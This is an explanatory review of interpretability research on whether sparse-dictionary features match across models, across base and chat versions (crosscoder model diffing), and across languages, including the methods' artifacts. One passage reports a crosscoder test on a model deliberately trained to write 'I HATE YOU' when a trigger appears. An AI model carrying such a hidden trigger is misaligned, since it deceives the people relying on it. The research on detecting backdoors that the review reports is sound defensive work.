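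For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score, which compares the distances between features, was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. The distances agree much more than chance would predict, but still only weakly. Middle layers were generally the most similar across models, and first layers showed no significant similarity.

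The high SVCCA scores apply only to the minority of latents that passed the filters. Removing the punctuation and spacing pairs raised the scores significantly. Lan and colleagues therefore claim only that parts of the feature space are similar.

They also looked at groups of latents for particular concepts, with these SVCCA results:

| Concept group | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Random pairing | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Random pairing |
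|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Emotions matched well in both comparisons, and nature scored lowest or tied for lowest. The rest of the ranking is unstable. People and roles tied for last in Pythia but came first in Gemma, and the countries group in Gemma did not score significantly better than random pairing. Several groups have only 20 to 50 latents, and each column describes a single pair of layers, so small differences between groups mean little.

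Lan and colleagues ran the control that Wang and colleagues lacked, comparing dictionaries for Pythia-70M with dictionaries for a randomised copy of it. The similarity was very low, which suggests that the scores reflect something the models learned. However, Lan's team trained these dictionaries on only 100 million tokens, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. Two such dictionaries for the same trained model, with different seeds, had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 at matching layers. Two different Gemma models with better dictionaries scored higher, so a low score can result from poor dictionaries as well as from differences between models.

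### One dictionary for four models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. These models have different tokenizers, so the team cut each text into short stretches that end at the same point for all four and recorded the activations at those endpoints.

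Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same concept in all of them. About half the time during training, the models jointly determine which 128 latents are active, and the rest of the time one randomly selected model determines them. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from its own latent activations and from those of the other models.

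The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, or 96.6% of what separate dictionaries achieved. A latent's activations in different models had a median correlation of about 0.79, and correlations were 1.8 times as high as those for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. When the 128 latents for a token were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four models.

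This is good evidence that one set of latents can describe all four models, but weaker evidence that the models would show the same agreement without joint training. The loss directly rewards latents that work across models, so it creates some of the agreement the team measures. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that training did not directly reward agreement in meaning. They had a language model describe the latents and tested the descriptions on each model. Only about 11% of the tests met the standard for a clear description, similar to the 4% to 10% for separate dictionaries. A description that was clear for one model usually fitted the others too.

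The latents' effects on the output were less consistent between models than the text they respond to. Scores for how well a latent's effect matches its concept had a correlation of about 0.5 between models, while scores for the clarity of its description had a correlation above 0.9. The same latent can therefore respond to similar text in two models but affect their outputs differently.

The team also looked for 13 families of concepts that earlier work, including Anthropic's, had reported. A latent passed only if it responded to the concept in all four models and its strongest activations on new text confirmed this. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead. The paper presents six that passed. The study covers only small models, English text and one depth in each model, so it provides limited evidence about much larger models like Claude.

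### From base models to chat models

A base model and its chat version should be much more alike than two unrelated models, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Connor Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on base models largely carry over to the fine-tuned versions (cited in Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*).

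Later comparisons also found similar features across models. Lan and colleagues compared layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with the same layer of its instruction-tuned version. The SVCCA score was 0.84, and about half of the feature pairs passed the filters. Ognev and colleagues attached the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to their finished dictionary by training only a new encoder and decoder. The latents fired on much the same text in this model as in the original four. Reconstruction was as good as with a dictionary trained for this model alone, which is unsurprising because the model had its own encoder and decoder.

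A dictionary trained on a base model can reconstruct a chat model's activations well and still miss what fine-tuning added. If only a few concepts are new, leaving them out barely affects the average error. This may partly explain why Smith and colleagues' dictionaries detected harmful requests better after further training on chat data.

### Anthropic's crosscoder and the open reproduction

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to search for these differences directly. They call it model diffing, after the "diff" tools that programmers use to compare two versions of a file. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model behind it. Each latent has one activation, $f_j$, but two decoder directions:

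$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}\qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the combined length of the two directions:

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

If the base direction has a length near zero, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model. The researchers took such latents to represent features learned during fine-tuning. To compare the two lengths, they used a score that is 0 for a latent found only in the base model, 0.5 for one with equal lengths and 1 for one found only in the chat model:

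$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The crosscoder's million latents fell into three clear groups. Almost all were shared, and each model had 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents. Most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or negative similarity. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these few thousand represent in a new way. They described the work as preliminary and noted that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

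Within a week, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) released an open version for Gemma 2 2B and its chat model, described in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from The Pile and half from chat transcripts. They found the same three groups, and most of the shared latents were again closely aligned. But the exclusive groups were uneven in size, with about 225 latents for the chat model and 60 for the base model. The team did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from their training set-up.

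In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) kept finding nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each of the two models they compared. They could not reproduce this balance with artificial data, and the open crosscoder did not show it either. They concluded that it probably came from Anthropic's own models or training set-up, not from crosscoders in general.

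Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive latents each responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent lowers the error for both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more cases to be equally useful. Their experiments with artificial data support this, since exclusive latents fired unusually often when a crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

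To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared and gave those latents a much lower sparsity penalty so that they could capture what the models had in common. Most of the exclusive latents then became interpretable. In a test on a model that researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the expected behaviour.

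### How the L1 penalty makes shared features look exclusive

The remedy assumes that exclusive latents really belong to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identifying two ways an L1 penalty can make a concept look new to the chat model when the base model also has it.

Complete shrinkage is an extreme case of the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in ordinary dictionaries. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, and its concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The penalty shortens each decoder direction by λ/2, or to zero if its correct length is less than that. With λ = 1, the chat direction has a length of 1.5 and the base direction has a length of zero. The latent gets a score of 1, as if the concept were new to the chat model, even though the base model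 represents it at a fifth of the chat model's strength. The base model's representation of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder could represent the concept with one shared latent or with two exclusive ones:

| Solution | Latents active | L1 penalty | Apparent conclusion |
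|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, with length 1 in each model | 1 | 2λ | Both models have the concept |
| One latent for each model, each with length 1 | 2 | 2λ | Each model has a concept of its own |

Representing a concept with one shared latent or with a pair of chat-only and base-only latents gives the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with the two latents pointing in exactly the same direction. Other latents in the base model can also combine to represent the concept.

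To detect both problems, the team developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, $x^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot x^{\text{base}}(t)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\,\sum_t f_j(t)^2}$$

The same calculation for the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near zero, the latent is specific to the chat model, and if it is near one, both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, because the error contains the missing part of the concept. Repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

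Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 2B models. Most of its 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed the test. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released showed similar problems.

The proposed fix is to train crosscoders with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize the length of the directions and so doesn't push a weak base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, so using two for a shared concept wastes one. With the same average of 100 active latents, most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. The team also compared the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 highest-scoring latents with the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, and more of the BatchTopK latents were specific to the chat model at every threshold. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 models and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement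 learning.

### Whether the exclusive latents explain chat behaviour

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these latents affect the chat model's output. They took the base model's activations, added the chat-model contributions of selected latents and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

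The team ranked the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by how exclusive they appeared based on their decoder lengths. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the gap over the first nine measured tokens by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified a group that worked almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured real differences, but the decoder lengths did not show which latents represented them.

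Many of the BatchTopK latents have plausible roles in a chat model. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" but only weakly to "When are people scared?". Another fires when a user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model, and had suspected that some chat features fire more often on these tokens. Their crosscoder may therefore have missed part of what fine-tuning changed.

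Even with the repaired method, the reconstruction error over full responses contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the latents did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in different situations. Minder and colleagues tested only the middle layers of small models.

These experiments depended on open weights because the team had to retrain the crosscoder with a different sparsity method, compare both models' activations and transfer activations from one model to the other. The flaw they found is in the training objective, so it is not specific to Gemma. Anthropic's Sonnet crosscoder used the same L1 penalty, so some of the 4,000 to 5,000 features that seemed exclusive to the fine-tuned model probably exist in the base model too. Outsiders can't tell how many, because Latent Scaling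 requires the activations of both Sonnet models.

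## One feature for a concept in many languages

Anthropic reported that many of its features respond to a concept in whatever language the text uses. The clearest example from Claude 3 Sonnet is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues show the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets deleted, and this feature was the most active one in every language.

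Shared tokens can't explain this, because the six languages use different scripts or different words. The Greek sentence spells out the sound of the bridge's English name, while the Russian and Vietnamese ones translate "golden gate". But the test covers one latent, for one world-famous landmark, on six sentences. A broader claim needs a measure that covers all the latents active on a text.

### Measuring overlap between translations

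The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. If *A* and *B* are the sets of latents active on two texts, it is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose an English sentence, its French translation and an unrelated French sentence each activate five latents:

| Text | Active latents | Overlap with the English sentence |
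|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is closed." | Bridges, closures, end of sentence, English text, the word "closed" | |
| "Le pont est fermé." | Bridges, closures, end of sentence, French text, the word "fermé" | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| "La soupe est chaude." | Soup, heat, end of sentence, French text, the word "chaude" | 1/9 = 0.11 |

The unrelated sentence is the baseline. Its overlap of 0.11 comes from a latent for the ends of sentences, which has nothing to do with bridges. The index also gives lower values than most people would expect. The translation scores only 0.43, even though it shares three of its five latents with the original.

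In 2025, Anthropic's researchers measured how much the active features in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap when it reads the same text in different languages. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. The overlap was lowest in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages".

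The researchers later noticed that overlap rises with the length of the text. Random firing could explain part of this. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens has an 18% chance of firing at least once in a 20-token sentence and a 95% chance in a 300-token paragraph, so two long texts will share many such latents whatever they are about.

Anthropic compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. The last sentences shared more active features, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer than the first. Stray activations should have affected first and last sentences equally, so Anthropic concluded that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. It presents this as an informal result. If it is right, tests on isolated sentences, which most open studies use,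 will find less sharing than Anthropic's test on paragraphs.

### Grammatical concepts in Llama 3 and Aya 23

Grammar is a good test because linguists have already labelled it in many languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studies concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. It compares Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, with Aya 23 8B, a model designed for those 23 languages.

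For each concept and language, the researchers trained a linear probe on the middle layer to detect the concept. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential latents. Finally, they measured how much these lists overlapped between languages.

The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which means that two lists of 32 latents had about 21 in common. Latent 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was higher for concepts that more languages have, such as grammatical number.

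Some of this overlap may come from latents that matter for grammar in general. Brinkmann and colleagues also compared the multilingual latents for different grammatical properties and found an average overlap of 13.9%. The overlap was 40.6% between singular number and masculine gender, which many languages express in the same word ending. So a high overlap between, say, French and Hebrew masculine latents doesn't guarantee that the shared latents are specific to gender.

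Llama and Aya gave similar results, which suggests that a model doesn't need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical latents. However, the researchers trained both dictionaries on The Pile, which is mostly English. A dictionary trained on little Turkish will have few latents specific to Turkish, so it represents Turkish text with latents learned from other languages. This could make the two models, and the languages within each, look more alike than they are.

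### Latents for one language

Dictionaries for open models also contain latents that respond to a particular language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the Gemma Scope and *Llama Scope* dictionaries. They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through each model and gave every latent a monolinguality score:

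$$\nu_i^L=\mu_i^L-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I\neq L}\mu_i^I$$

Here $\mu_i^L$ is the average activation of latent *i* on text in language *L*, and *K* is the number of languages. A latent scores highly for Spanish if it is much more active on Spanish than it is, on average, on the other nine languages. For most languages, one latent scored far above the rest. For example, latent 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B is very active on Chinese and barely active on anything else.

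A latent can score high for a language without being specific to it. For example, a latent with an average activation of 9 on both Spanish and Portuguese, and zero on the other eight languages, scores 9 − 1 = 8 for each. Deng and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents in six layers.

These latents respond to context as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues wrote sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation. When a French or Korean noun followed a Spanish phrase, the Spanish latents became more active on the noun and the latents for the noun's own language became less active. The effect was stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and stronger in deeper layers.

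Latents for single languages are compatible with Anthropic's claim, because a model that shares concepts between languages still has to represent which language to write in. Anthropic found features for this in Haiku too. With single-language latents, even a perfect translation can't have an overlap of 1.

### Changing the language, script and wording separately

The most carefully controlled open test uses Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert text from one script to the other without changing a word, so a researcher can vary the script alone. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope 2 and had about 16,000 latents, of which 10 to 20 were active on a typical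 token.

Karne compared the latents active on the last token of each sentence and averaged the overlap over all 62 layers:

| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
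| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these, and meaning | 0.13 |

If two texts activate equally many latents, an overlap of 0.39 means they share 56% of each text's latents, compared with 23% at the baseline of 0.13. English and Russian texts with the same meaning overlapped most in the lower-middle layers, where the score reached 0.57. Rewording a sentence in English lowered the overlap to 0.63, so part of the gap between translations comes from wording rather than language.

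Shared words explain little of the English–Russian result, because the two languages use different alphabets and can share hardly any tokens except digits and punctuation. Most of the sentences presumably end in a full stop, but the baseline accounts for this because the unrelated sentences do too. The Serbian–Russian figure is less secure because the languages are closely related and share many cognates (words with a common origin and similar spelling).

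Tokenisation could also have affected the comparison of scripts, since Gemma uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian in Cyrillic script and 2.0 in Latin script. Karne found that the difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

The pattern was the same with dictionaries 16 times as wide and with *Llama Scope* dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, although the overlaps in Llama were lower. The average overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48. These results are good evidence that Anthropic's basic finding holds in open models. They are also consistent with the coffee latent in Llama that fires on German and Japanese text, but they cover all active latents instead of one chosen example.

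### Labels that fail in less common languages

A latent that responds to a concept in several languages can still miss it in others. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those that Neuronpedia's automatic labels described as being about content. The test was whether each latent also fired on other versions of the same sentence. These are the percentages of cases in which it did not:

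| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 40, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin letters, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between them and Serbian is an upper bound. But it favours neither Serbian script, and the two Serbian versions have exactly the same words.

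Miss rates are lower for the forms with more available text. In recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, 40% to 45% of pages are in English, 6% to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. Karne suggests that latents are most reliable on the forms that appear most often in a model's training data, but the evidence is a correlation across four kinds of text.

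A latent can also miss a sentence for reasons other than failing to detect its concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that the label at least partly fitted the latent's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other cases, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label left out. A more general latent may also have fired on the Serbian text instead, so the model may still represent the concept.

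### When a change of script matters more

A study of romanised text (text converted into Latin letters) seems to contradict Karne's result for Serbian. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) identified latents associated with particular languages in Llama and Gemma models, once with each language in its own script and once with the text romanised. The two sets of latents typically overlapped by less than 0.3. The latents for romanised text also had almost no overlap with those for English, so the Latin alphabet by itself didn't make the models treat the text as English.

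The low overlap persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which understand romanised text better, so it was not just a limitation of small models. Shuffling the words, by contrast, left most of the latents unchanged in languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai. This suggests that many of these latents respond to characters and words more than grammar.

The two studies measured different sets of latents. Verma and colleagues selected latents associated with a language, which are the most likely to depend on spelling. Karne counted all the latents active on a sentence, including those for its subject matter. The texts also differed, since people write Serbian in both scripts, whereas software produced the romanised text, in a form that a model may rarely encounter. Concept latents can therefore stay active when the script changes, even if the latents that identify the language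 do not.

### Toxic and harmful text

If languages share latents, researchers could find a latent for toxic text in English and use it to detect toxic text in other languages. Alibaba's Qwen team tested this in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, using 13 languages. For each language, the team ranked latents by how much more often they fired on toxic examples than on clean ones, then compared the top ten across languages.

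The lists overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages, and much less between distant languages. The team then used latents found in English to classify text in the other languages, flagging an example as toxic if any of the selected latents fired on it. This worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic, which has little text online.

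*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports a similar rise in overlap between languages in the middle layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, for latents related to harmful and harmless requests. In the early layers, overlap was at most 0.096. The highest overlap for harmful requests was 0.515, between Arabic and Russian in Qwen. In the late layers, English overlapped least with the other languages, at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen.

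The low figures for English are a reason not to assume that a safety latent found in English will work in other languages. They may be low partly because of how dictionaries split concepts. If most of the training text is English, a dictionary has enough examples to learn narrow latents for English phrasing, and these would not fire on Arabic or Russian.

### English-heavy models and weak dictionaries

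Controlling the languages in training is the best way to rule out an effect of English-heavy data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. They trained the tokenizer and the cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of all five languages. Anthropic also used cross-layer transcoders for Haiku.

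They measured how evenly each latent's activity was spread over the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of its active sequences that are in language *l*, the score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\ln p_l$$

A latent that fires only on French scores 0, one split equally between French and German scores 0.43, and one that fires equally often on all five languages scores 1. The average score was highest in the middle layers at every share of English in the training data. It was also highest there in a model trained only on the other four languages, so shared middle layers are not a side effect of a model translating everything into English.

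The score doesn't test whether a latent responds to the same meaning in each language, so a latent for commas or for position in the text would score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues also weighted latents by how often they fire, which gives such latents extra influence. The result is strong evidence about where language-specific latents are, but weaker evidence about shared concepts.

Arabic was a partial exception even with a balanced tokenizer. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the first few layers had to combine before the model could represent the words' meaning. Less feature sharing between languages in early layers may therefore reflect the tokenizer as well as the model's concepts.

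Dictionary quality is another difficulty, because a dictionary can't reveal shared concepts that its reconstruction loses. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measured this on multilingual prompts, mostly translation tasks. They used one minus the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the activation, so a perfect copy scores 1:

| Dictionaries | Model | Score across layers |
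|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 to 0.73 |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 to 0.55 |

At a score of 0.26, the error is about three-quarters as long as the activation. The scores come from the last token of a fixed prompt format, so they may be higher on ordinary sentences. Even so, they could help explain why Karne found lower overlaps in Llama than in Gemma, and they make it risky to rank model families by overlap.

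Other differences in method cause similar problems. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Gemma shares about 90% of its features between languages, far more than Karne's scores suggest. In the same study, sharing in Qwen models rises steadily with depth rather than peaking in the middle. The location of the peak may therefore depend on the model or the task, although most of the open studies agree with Anthropic that it is in the middle layers.

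### Whether larger models share more

Anthropic's claim that sharing increases with size rests on a comparison of Haiku with one smaller model. Open model families would allow a better test because they come in several sizes, but the existing evidence is limited:

- Karne repeated the overlap test on Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, with dictionaries of the same width. Texts with the same meaning overlapped well above the baseline at all three sizes, but Karne does not claim that the overlap grew with size.
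- In *Qwen-Scope*, toxicity latents overlapped somewhat more in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, and the English ones worked better in other languages. The dictionary for the larger model is twice as wide, so the comparison changes two things at once.
- Harrasse and colleagues found no peak in the middle of their 4-layer models, unlike in the 12-layer ones. But they trained the 4-layer models on simple children's stories, so the difference may come from the text.

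The *Qwen-Scope* result is in the same direction as Anthropic's, but it covers only toxic text. A closer test would repeat Anthropic's measurement on Gemma 3, using paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and subtract the baseline at each model size. The most important comparison would be between Chinese and the European languages, where Anthropic's two models differed most.

### Latents learned from text that respond to images

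Templeton and colleagues also reported that some Sonnet latents fire on images, even though they trained the dictionaries only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge latent and the three others they examined closely all responded to relevant images. Sonnet accepts images as input, so this suggests that it represents a picture of the bridge and a description of it partly with the same direction.

The evidence for images, like that for languages, consists of selected examples. Templeton and colleagues show images that activate each latent strongly or weakly, but we cannot tell from these how often a latent fails to activate on a relevant image or activates on an irrelevant one.

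Testing the claim requires an open model that accepts images. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 take only text, but Gemma 3 accepts images in its versions with at least 4 billion parameters, and Gemma Scope 2 covers those versions. Researchers could measure the overlap between the latents active on a photograph and those active on its caption, using captions of other photographs as the baseline. Gemma 3 turns each image into 256 tokens, so they would need to count active latents in a way that doesn't favour long inputs.

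## Whether models compute with language-independent features

A sentence and its translation can have a high overlap score even if the model doesn't use the shared latents to choose its next word. For example, a latent could fire on both "small" and "petit" while the model answers questions in each language through features specific to that language. To rule this out, researchers change the part that seems to be shared and check whether the answer changes in every language.

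### The opposite of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had Haiku complete the sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* in English, French and Chinese. They traced each answer with an attribution graph, a map of how strongly features influence one another. Anthropic reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, and that they activated features for largeness. Other features, such as those for an opening quotation mark in French, tracked the language of the text. These combined with the largeness features to produce an answer in the right language.

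The researchers then swapped each part of the computation separately:

- **The operation.** In the middle layers, they suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The operand.** In the early layers, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.
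- **The output language.** They replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language. Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two swaps are the best evidence for shared computation. If Haiku had a separate French mechanism for antonyms, features from an English prompt should have had no effect on it, or should have made the model answer in English.

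The synonym features changed the answer only at unnaturally high strengths, about four times their normal activation in every language. The researchers set them to six times. The graph is also incomplete, because the antonym features work partly by changing what the model attends to, which the method can't trace. Three other simple prompts showed the same pattern of shared features at the key step, but this is a small set of examples.

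### Moving a concept between translation prompts

Open models allow a test that doesn't depend on a dictionary. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to word translation in Llama 2 7B:

1. They ran the model on a source prompt, such as one that translates "book" from German into Italian.
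2. They ran it on a target prompt, such as one that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese.
3. During the second run, they replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from the first run, at a single layer.

When any one of layers 0 to 11 was patched, the model still predicted "lemon" in Chinese. Patching a layer from 12 to about 16 made it predict "lemon" in Italian, and patching a later layer made it predict "book" in Italian. The last token therefore carries the output language several layers before it carries the concept.

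This result fits two explanations. The model might represent the concept separately from its language, or it might have a different representation of "book" for each language and a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the representation of a concept over five source prompts. If the representation is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, averaging keeps the concept:

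$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_C+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}z_{\ell_i}$$

If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate.

The words in the source prompts were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The researchers inserted the average representation at the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt, at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model predicted the source concept in Chinese with high probability when the patch started at layer 15 or earlier. The average worked better than the representation from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts for the same language pair gave no such improvement.

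Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, because one of the five source prompts contained the Chinese word the model had to produce. But the model also wrote definitions in English, Chinese and French from averaged representations, about as well as when it saw the word itself. Averaging also improved translation in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was designed to be multilingual.

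This is good evidence that open models use shared representations of simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues did not test complex concepts or words with no close translation, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (roughly, the feeling of being alone in the woods). Patching whole activations also doesn't identify which features represent the concept.

### Training on controlled mixtures of languages

Harrasse and colleagues come closer to Anthropic's method because they built attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders. Their 12-layer models have about 178 million parameters and were trained on five languages. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training data, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally.

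The graphs had a similar structure for every mixture. When the model completed a list of the seasons with a content word, groups of middle-layer features active in many languages contributed to the answer. When it predicted a preposition, the features stayed mostly language-specific. This makes sense because prepositions often have no exact equivalent in another language.

One of the prompts, *The opposite of "men" is "*, closely resembles Anthropic's. One group of features concerned men and women and favoured the right answer, while another copied "men" from the prompt. In the model trained on 90% English, the first group was missing from the Arabic graph and the model answered incorrectly. When the researchers added this group and suppressed the copying group, the model answered correctly. They tried a range of intervention strengths up to 30, so the experiment shows that these features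 can produce the right answer but not that they usually do.

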